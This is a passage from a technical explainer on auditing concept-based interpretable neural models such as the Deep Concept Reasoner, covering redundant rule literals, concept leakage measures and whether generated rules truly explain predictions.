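The procedure needs adjusting for the other models. A logic explained network always writes the opposite sign after a flip, so the useful check is whether its prediction changes. In CMR, changing only the truth degree tests the selected rule, but the selector still picks the same rule if it reads the image. A neural DNF model has fixed weights and doesn't write a new rule.

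### Testing an omitted concept

A concept is irrelevant to a decision only if no value of it would change that decision, which is a stronger requirement than being missing from the printed rule. An auditor checking one prediction keeps the other concepts at their actual values, while an auditor checking a whole class must confirm that the concept has no effect for any possible combination of the others.

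In DCR, an omitted concept can still affect the rule because each concept's relevance depends on the scores of the others. In the earlier example with τ = 1, "yellow" had a raw score of 3, "round" 2 and "soft" 0. Only the first two were above the average, so the rule was yellow ∧ ¬round. Suppose a firm fruit has these scores, and the auditor changes "soft" from absent to present, which raises its score to 3.5. The average is now 2.83, so the rule includes "soft" and no longer requires that the fruit not be round.

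The auditor therefore has to regenerate the rule for this test too. If the model uses graded values, as DCR and logic explained networks with an entropy-based layer can, values between 0 and 1 are also worth trying.

For a fixed set of rules, a computer can check every combination of concept values. With 20 concepts, testing whether one of them matters means comparing about half a million pairs of inputs. Larger sets of concepts need a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. The auditor uses the solver to look for two inputs that differ only in "soft" and get different answers. If no such pair exists, "soft" is irrelevant to the rules.

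### Redundant literals and overlapping rules

A literal can also appear in a rule without being needed. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, distinguish two ways in which this happens:

- **Local redundancy:** the other literals in the rule already imply this one. If an image can't be both a one and a three, "not three" is redundant in a rule that requires "one".
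- **Global redundancy:** removing the literal only admits examples that other rules for the same class already accept. If the banana rules are yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ soft and yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ ¬soft, "soft" is redundant in the first rule because the second covers the firm fruits.

The solver can check whether a literal is locally or globally redundant. The literal is locally redundant if there is no possible example in which the rest of the rule is true and the literal is false. It is globally redundant if every such example is accepted by at least one other rule for the class. The order in which redundant literals are removed matters, because removing one can make another necessary.

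These checks need a list of possible concept combinations, and hidden concepts again cause problems here. For example, the rule for odd digits that begins with "one" negates the other nine digits. If the list allows only images with exactly one recognised digit, the solver can remove either the nine negations or "one". Removing "one" leaves only negations, which a blurred image can satisfy.

If the list states only that an image contains *at most* one digit, the nine negations are still redundant, but "one" is not. The simplified rule then applies only if a person, or at least the encoder, has recognised a one. An auditor should therefore exclude the case where every concept is 0 only if it can't occur.

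Siala and colleagues also test for negative overlap, where two rules for different classes can both be true of the same example. They prove that if no rules overlap in this way and no literal is redundant, the concepts in a rule that fires form a minimal explanation. None of these concepts can be left out, and as long as they keep their values, no change to the others can alter the prediction, so a concept missing from the rule is irrelevant to that prediction.

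Common rule learners often fail to meet these conditions. Siala and colleagues examined 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, treating each path through a tree as a rule. All 175 trees they could analyse within an hour had at least one globally redundant literal, and on average 33% of the literals were globally redundant. Of 177 trees from a learner that searches for optimal trees, 135 had globally redundant literals, which made up an average of 10% of the literals in those trees.

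Trees have no overlapping rules, but other rule sets do. In rule sets from a tool called Orange, about half of all pairs of rules for different classes overlapped. In those from Boomer, which is designed to combine many overlapping rules to improve accuracy, 99% did.

Siala and colleagues didn't test neural concept models, but some of these have the same problems. For example, CMR's rulebook for restaurant reviews contains overlapping rules. When Baugh and colleagues extract rules from neural DNF models, they remove any rule that a shorter rule from the same node already covers. Rules from different nodes can still be redundant, and in one of their examples, one node's rule covers everything that another node's rule accepts.

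The guarantee also assumes that the rules themselves make the prediction. It can apply to a logic program extracted from a neural DNF model if the program replaces the network. It doesn't apply to the class rules of a logic explained network or of DCR, because neither model predicts with them. In CMR, the selector can change the answer even if no literal in the rulebook is redundant.

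## Testing whether the rule explains the prediction

A rule can be free of redundant literals and still be a poor explanation, because the networks that write it may already have information about the class that the concepts don't contain. Fidelity doesn't detect this. An auditor has to ask four separate questions:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the Booleanised rule give the model's answer? | Round the values, evaluate the rule and count the disagreements |
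| Does the pooled class rule match the model on new data? | Join the rules from the training examples with "or" and compare the result with the model on other examples |
| Do the concepts alone determine which rule the model uses? | Find examples with identical concept values and see whether they get different answers |
| Do the concepts mean what their names say? | Compare them with labels for the individual image, then replace them with correct values and see whether accuracy falls |

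### Agreement between the rule and the model

The design of the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) almost guarantees that it passes the first test, because rounding rarely changes the outcome of a minimum. The test is more useful for logic explained networks, whose rules can disagree with a fifth of the predictions, and for neural DNF models, which can change when thresholding turns their weights into rules. It is also useful for CLMN, which uses DCR's sign and relevance networks but doesn't predict from its rules alone, so its rules can differ from the predictions they accompany.

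The pooled class rule is a harder test for DCR. A conjunction enters the class rule if DCR used it to accept even one training example. Suppose 100 fruits are all yellow and not round, 40 of them bananas and 60 of them yellow courgettes, and DCR classifies every one correctly. The pooled rule for "banana" then contains yellow ∧ ¬round, so all 100 fruits satisfy it. The pooled rule for "courgette" may well contain the same conjunction, in which case they all satisfy that rule too.

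Counting the two kinds of error separately helps show whether more data could fix them. If the class rule rejects an example that the model accepts, the training data may not have produced the right conjunction, and more data could fix that. More data won't help if the rule accepts examples that the model rejects, because adding conjunctions with "or" never makes the rule reject something it already accepts. If those examples have the same concept values as examples the model accepts, the model must be using something other than the concept values.

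### How DCR can choose the answer with the rule

In DCR, a literal is true if the concept's sign matches its value. If the truth degrees are all 0 or 1, the sign network can therefore produce either answer for any example:

- For "yes", it gives every relevant concept the sign that matches its value. Every literal is 1, and so is the minimum.
- For "no", it gives one relevant concept the opposite sign. That literal is 0, and so is the minimum.

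This works whatever the concept values are. A banana and a yellow courgette might get these rules for the class "banana":

| Fruit | Yellow | Round | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | yellow ∧ ¬round | yes |
| Courgette | 1 | 0 | yellow ∧ round | no |

DCR evaluates both rules exactly. But the reason it gives for rejecting the courgette is that it isn't round, and the banana isn't round either. The answers differ only because "round" has a different sign in each rule, and a neural network computed those signs from the embedding.

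Graded values don't prevent this. If a concept's truth degree is 0.9, a matching sign gives a literal of 0.9 and the opposite sign gives 0.1. In general, a matching sign gives at least 0.5 and the opposite sign at most 0.5, so the sign still decides the answer unless the truth degree is exactly 0.5. The sign network has to use one embedding at a time, but this is a weak restriction because a concept embedding model can compute every embedding from the whole input. The embedding of "round" can therefore also hold information about the courgette's skin.

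The Concept-based Memory Reasoner needs three stored rules to get the same freedom. DCR needs none, since it writes a new rule each time.

Corrections can then have strange effects. Suppose a person sets "round" to 1 for both fruits and DCR keeps its rules. DCR now rejects the banana and accepts the courgette, so the same correction has changed their answers in opposite directions, even though the two fruits had identical concept values.

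None of this proves that a trained DCR behaves this way. If the concepts determine the class, the networks can reach full accuracy with one sensible set of rules, and the copied signs in those rules may be harmless. The weakness becomes visible on tasks where the concepts do not determine the class.

### Two tasks where the concepts aren't enough

Dot, which Barbiero and colleagues call "Vector" in their appendix, is such a task by design. Its two concepts compare two hidden vectors in a plane, v₁ and v₂, with fixed reference vectors. The class depends on whether v₁ and v₂ point broadly the same way, that is, have a positive dot product. The model receives only the sum and difference of v₁ and v₂.

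That input is enough to determine the class, because v₁·v₂ = (|v₁ + v₂|² − |v₁ − v₂|²) / 4. The dot product is positive exactly when the sum of the two vectors is longer than their difference.

The concepts don't determine the class, because each one only places a vector in one half of the plane. If every direction is equally likely, two vectors in the same half are less than 90° apart 75% of the time. The best possible rule over the true concepts is therefore right 75% of the time if the reference vectors lie along the same line. If they are at right angles, the concepts give no information about the class and the best rule is right 50% of the time, with accuracy at other angles falling between 50% and 75%.

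On Dot and the celebrity photographs, DCR beat interpretable models that use only truth degrees by up to about 25% in the area under the ROC curve. DCR also evaluates its rules on truth degrees, so the embeddings can help it only through the signs and relevances. The gain on Dot must therefore have come from the choice of rule, though this is an inference, since Barbiero and colleagues didn't measure how much that choice contributes. Greater flexibility can't explain the gain, because a decision tree can represent every possible rule over two yes-or-no concepts.

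Barbiero and colleagues broadly agree about the source of the gain. They point out that the embeddings hold more information than the truth degrees, and found that decision trees and logistic regression also usually improved when trained on embeddings. They consider those versions uninterpretable but DCR interpretable, because DCR's rules mention only concepts.

For example, two pairs of vectors in Dot can both have the concept values (1, 1) while one pair is 30° apart and the other 120° apart. To classify both correctly, DCR has to accept the first pair and reject the second. If both concepts are relevant, the first pair gets the rule c₁ ∧ c₂, and the second gets a rule with at least one negation, such as c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. A reader would conclude that c₂ counts for the class in the first case and against it in the second, but the pairs differ in their angle, which neither rule includes.

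The results on the celebrity photographs are less clear. Two of the three concepts in the test were new to DCR, but it still gave them signs and relevances that led to good predictions. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to information in the embeddings about correlations between the old and new concepts.

Another possible explanation is that the vectors for the two new concepts contained information about the class before DCR's own training began. The vectors came from a concept embedding model, and such models train on class labels as well as concept labels. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

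### How many points the choice of rule is worth

We can measure how much the choice of rule contributes to accuracy. Suppose 100 examples share one concept vector, with 60 in one class and 40 in the other. Any function of the concepts must give all 100 the same answer, so it gets at most 60 right. If DCR gets 95 right, at least 35 of those correct answers are due to its choice of rule.

For a whole dataset, the ceiling is the number of examples in the most common class for each concept vector, added up and divided by the total:

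| Concept vector | Examples | In the most common class | Model correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 92 | +2 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 198 | −2 |
| All | 400 | 350 (87.5%) | 385 (96.25%) | +35 (8.75 points) |

The overall difference is only 8.75 points, but it comes almost entirely from vector A, where the concepts barely help, so it is worth reporting the difference for each concept vector, or at least for the common ones.

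The result depends on which concept values go into the table. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, and the ceiling is 75% for its own rounded concept predictions and 60% for the correct concepts. The 20 points above 75% come from the choice of rule. The 15 points between 60% and 75% come from concept predictions that contain more information about the class than the correct concepts do, so the model fails the fourth test.

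Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the ceiling for correct concepts to define a leakage score, which they adapted from earlier work by Marconato and colleagues:

Λ = max(model accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

Kalampalikis and colleagues give an example with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Their incomplete set of concepts sorts the ten classes into only six groups, so T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops". The best possible rule can get one class right in each group, for an accuracy of 60%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.19%, so its leakage score is about 31 points, although it predicted 96.74% of the concepts correctly. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the correct ones, its accuracy fell to about 60%.

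Allowing each class to receive information only from its own concepts removed this leakage. Accuracy dropped to about 57% and the score to zero. Restricting only the connections between concepts was much less effective and left accuracy at 90%.

Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a side channel, a separate path that carries information around the concepts, because such models are meant to exceed the ceiling. DCR has no path called a side channel, but its embeddings also carry information around the concepts, through the signs. Exempting DCR would hide this flow of information, which is what an auditor wants to find.

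For models with a side channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues instead calculate the share of the model's predictive power that comes from the concepts, and ask for more than half. That measure could mislead an auditor who applied it to DCR. Suppose the concept values carry no information about the class, each is equally often 0 and 1, and DCR produces its answer by choosing signs that match or mismatch those values. Neither the values nor the signs predict the answer alone, but together they predict it perfectly. The calculation would give the concepts half the credit, even though all the information about the class came through the signs.

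The ceiling also has practical limits. In the usual version of the bird data, every species has its own list of concepts, so the correct concepts give 100% accuracy and the leakage score is always zero. With 112 concepts, the model may also predict a different concept vector for almost every image, and the table above would then set the ceiling near 100% whatever the model does. Training a strong classifier on the concepts and measuring its accuracy on separate data avoids this, but a poor classifier will make the ceiling too low and the leakage look too high.

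A model with accuracy at or below the ceiling may still use information that the concepts don't contain, because that information can change how likely a class is without changing the best guess. Suppose 100 examples share a concept vector and 80 of them are bananas. The embeddings split them into two groups of 50, one with 50 bananas and the other with 30. "Banana" is the best guess for both groups, so accuracy stays at 80%, even though the embeddings contain extra information about the class.

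An information measure detects this. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the class, c the correct concepts, ĉ the model's representation of them and H the remaining uncertainty. In the banana example, the uncertainty falls from 0.72 bits to 0.49, so the leakage is about 0.24 bits. To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the correct concepts and another on both those concepts and the model's representation of them, then compare the classifiers' average errors on a logarithmic scale.

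Tests of the leakage estimate mainly used artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage. The estimate generally rose and fell with the true amount, and it was most reliable when the classifiers were boosted decision trees (XGBoost). Some estimates on small datasets were negative, although leakage can't be negative, so a small positive estimate from a small dataset is also weak evidence of leakage.

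For DCR, an auditor could replace ĉ with the signs and relevances, and c with the rounded concept predictions. The result would estimate how much information the choice of rule adds about the class beyond the concept values. Using the embeddings instead would show only what information was available to the networks, which may be more than they used.

A more direct test is to remove the extra information by replacing each concept's embedding with one of two averages, computed over the training examples where the concept is present or over those where it is absent. Examples with the same concept vector then get the same rule, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. DCR's networks weren't trained on these averages, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar inputs. Retraining the sign and relevance networks on the averages avoids this problem.

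Comparing accuracy doesn't show whether a rule explains the prediction. The *Neural Concept Verifier* paper trained DCR in 36 configurations per dataset and reported results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on COCOLogic-10, but DCR didn't scale to ImageNet. Such a search is a reasonable way to make DCR a strong competitor, but the most accurate configuration may be the one that extracts the most information from the embeddings, and its rules may explain the least.

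### Accurate concepts that don't mean what they say

Concept accuracy is a poor test of whether a model's concepts have their intended meaning. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, giving the concept error a different weight in each. Both models had 100% concept and class accuracy. When the correct concepts replaced the predicted ones, one model did as well as a predictor trained on correct concepts, while the other fell 67 points short.

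This is possible because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a value falls. A model can use 0.6 and 0.9 as two different signals, and both count as correct when the concept is present. The predictor learns to use these signals, which are lost when a person replaces the value with 1.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept records. The model may learn to store this information in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the information the predictor receives about the cancer's spread.

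DCR's answers are less exposed to this problem, because with the minimum and a threshold of 0.5, only the rounded truth degrees matter. But a concept can still have the wrong meaning altogether, as when a model swaps two digits in both its concepts and its rules. Only a comparison with labelled images reveals such a mistake. The labels have to describe the individual image, since labels for a whole species would miss errors in single photographs.

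According to Parisini and colleagues, a fall in accuracy when correct concepts replace the predicted ones always indicates leakage, but a model that responds well to the replacement may leak too, particularly if it uses concept embeddings.

### What concept embeddings contain

Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in concept embedding models on three artificial datasets, the bird dataset, and a dataset of skin lesion images. Their measurements are directly relevant to DCR, which usually gets its embeddings from such a model.

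They first estimated how much information about the class each concept's embedding contains. Models whose embeddings contained more had higher class accuracy, while concept accuracy was related to neither class accuracy nor the amount of information. They also cite an earlier result on the birds, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left class accuracy about the same. If removing that many concepts makes so little difference, the information about the species must reach the prediction in some other way.

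The next test measured how much each embedding reveals about the other concepts. In a model with one number per concept, more weight on the concept error generally reduces this leakage. In the embedding models, it increased the leakage, even though the probabilities became cleaner.

In DCR, the vectors may therefore still hold the leaked information even if the truth degrees in the rules pass every check.

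Training with corrections can add another kind of leakage. Training a concept embedding model sometimes involves setting a concept's probability to its true value, so that the predictor receives the pure "present" or "absent" vector. The model can lower its error by storing more information about the class in whichever vector is correct for the image. When a person later makes the right correction, they select the more informative vector, and accuracy improves for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird dataset and one of the artificial datasets, but not on the other three.

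The embedding scores have no natural zero, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Estimates of information are biased in a way that depends on the number of dimensions, which kept Parisini and colleagues from subtracting what a correct yes-or-no concept would reveal, as they do for single numbers. They also didn't test DCR, and their measurements alone can't show that the sign network uses the information in a vector, though the result on Dot makes this likely.

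### The argument that models need leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga supports his defence of leakage with an experiment on the bird data that used only 22 of the 112 concepts. A leak-free model reached 47.61%, while a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.31%, with nearly the same concept accuracy.

He calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation contains the class information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that penalises errors made when every concept has its correct value. With this term, the model with 500 extra values improved when people corrected its concepts, whereas corrections often have no effect on similar models.

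He also compared the weights of the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species in the leaky model were also among the five largest in the leak-free model. Two leak-free models with different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model seems to use the concepts in much the same way as the leak-free one. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01.

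This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts as intended, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. The comparison covers only the five largest of 522 weights, and the other 517 can have a large combined effect even if each is small. The extra values also raised accuracy by 26 points.

In another experiment, he took an ordinary network, chose 22 neurons, and set them to the correct concept values while training the network with the new term. The network learned to respond to corrections even though he never trained the neurons to predict the concepts. A good response to corrections therefore doesn't show that a model's uncorrected predictions, which a rule is supposed to explain, come from the concepts.

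Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations from such models are partial, but argues that a partial explanation is better from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one. Parisini and colleagues instead recommend training several classifiers on the correct concepts before building anything. If none is accurate enough and no more concepts are available, they would conclude that the task isn't suitable for a concept-based model.

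The choice between these views depends on what the explanation is for. A birdwatcher who wants a good identification and some idea of the reasons is clearly better off with 73% and a partial explanation than with 47%. But a partial explanation doesn't help a hospital that has to show that a forbidden factor played no part in a decision, because the factor may be in the part the explanation leaves out.

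The defence also fits DCR less well than the model with 500 extra values. That model keeps its unlabelled information in a separate place, where anyone can see it and measure its effect. DCR prints a rule that the fruit is a banana *if and only if* it is yellow and not round, with no indication that the rule is partial. If the extra information reverses a sign, as with the courgette, it changes what the concept appears to mean instead of adding to it.

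### Whether executing a readable rule is enough

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, the paper with the thermostat example, defends the design that DCR and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner share. Its name for this design is "neural generation and interpretable execution". A neural network generates the concepts and the parameters of a simple model, such as a rule, and the simple model makes the prediction:

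P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c, w) · P(c, w | x)

The sum runs over the concept values c and parameters w (with an integral if w is continuous). The first factor is the readable step and the second is the neural network. Barbiero and colleagues argue that people can understand one step without understanding the steps before it, just as someone can use a thermostat without knowing electronics. They leave the generation of the concepts to a separate check.

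Under one proposed test, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and "accurately forecast the system outputs". Formally, the user must get the same answer whether they translate the machine's variables into human terms and then reason about them, or let the machine calculate and then translate the result.

On Dot, the result of the test depends on whether the user predicts DCR's answer before or after seeing the generated rule. Suppose the user knows only that both concepts are true. If DCR always gets the class right, the user can't predict its answer more than 75% of the time, however long they study the model, because the same concept values lead to "yes" for some pairs and "no" for others. If the user also sees the rule, they can predict the answer every time, because c₁ ∧ c₂ gives "yes" and c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ gives "no". But by then the network has already used the input to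 choose the rule, and the user only has to work out what the rule implies.

So DCR passes the test for the readable step but fails it for the step from concepts to class. Barbiero and colleagues want to check one step at a time because checking a system completely takes 2ⁿ cases for n yes-or-no variables. Dot has only four combinations of concept values, few enough to check by hand, but the difficulty remains. The separate check they suggest for the concepts should also cover the rules, since the same neural step generates both.

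The problem can also arise in linear models. In one illustration, a self-driving car's linear model gives an ambulance a weight of 2 in favour of braking. If a network generates the weights for each scene, it could give an ambulance a weight of −2 in the next scene, and both calculations would be equally easy to follow.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition, under which a class is conditionally interpretable given a set of variables if nothing else in the input provides further information about the class. On Dot, the two concepts don't meet this condition, because the lengths of the sum and the difference still reveal the class. The paper includes the model's parameters among the variables when the prediction depends on them. The condition then holds for a DCR that classifies every pair correctly, but only because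 the rule supplies the information that the concepts lack.

The same paper acknowledges that generating parameters for each input makes the model's behaviour on unseen data unpredictable, because nobody knows the parameters in advance. It recommends a fixed memory of rules like that of the Concept-based Memory Reasoner. But the choice among the stored rules still depends on the input, so an auditor has to compare examples with identical concept values for that kind of model too.
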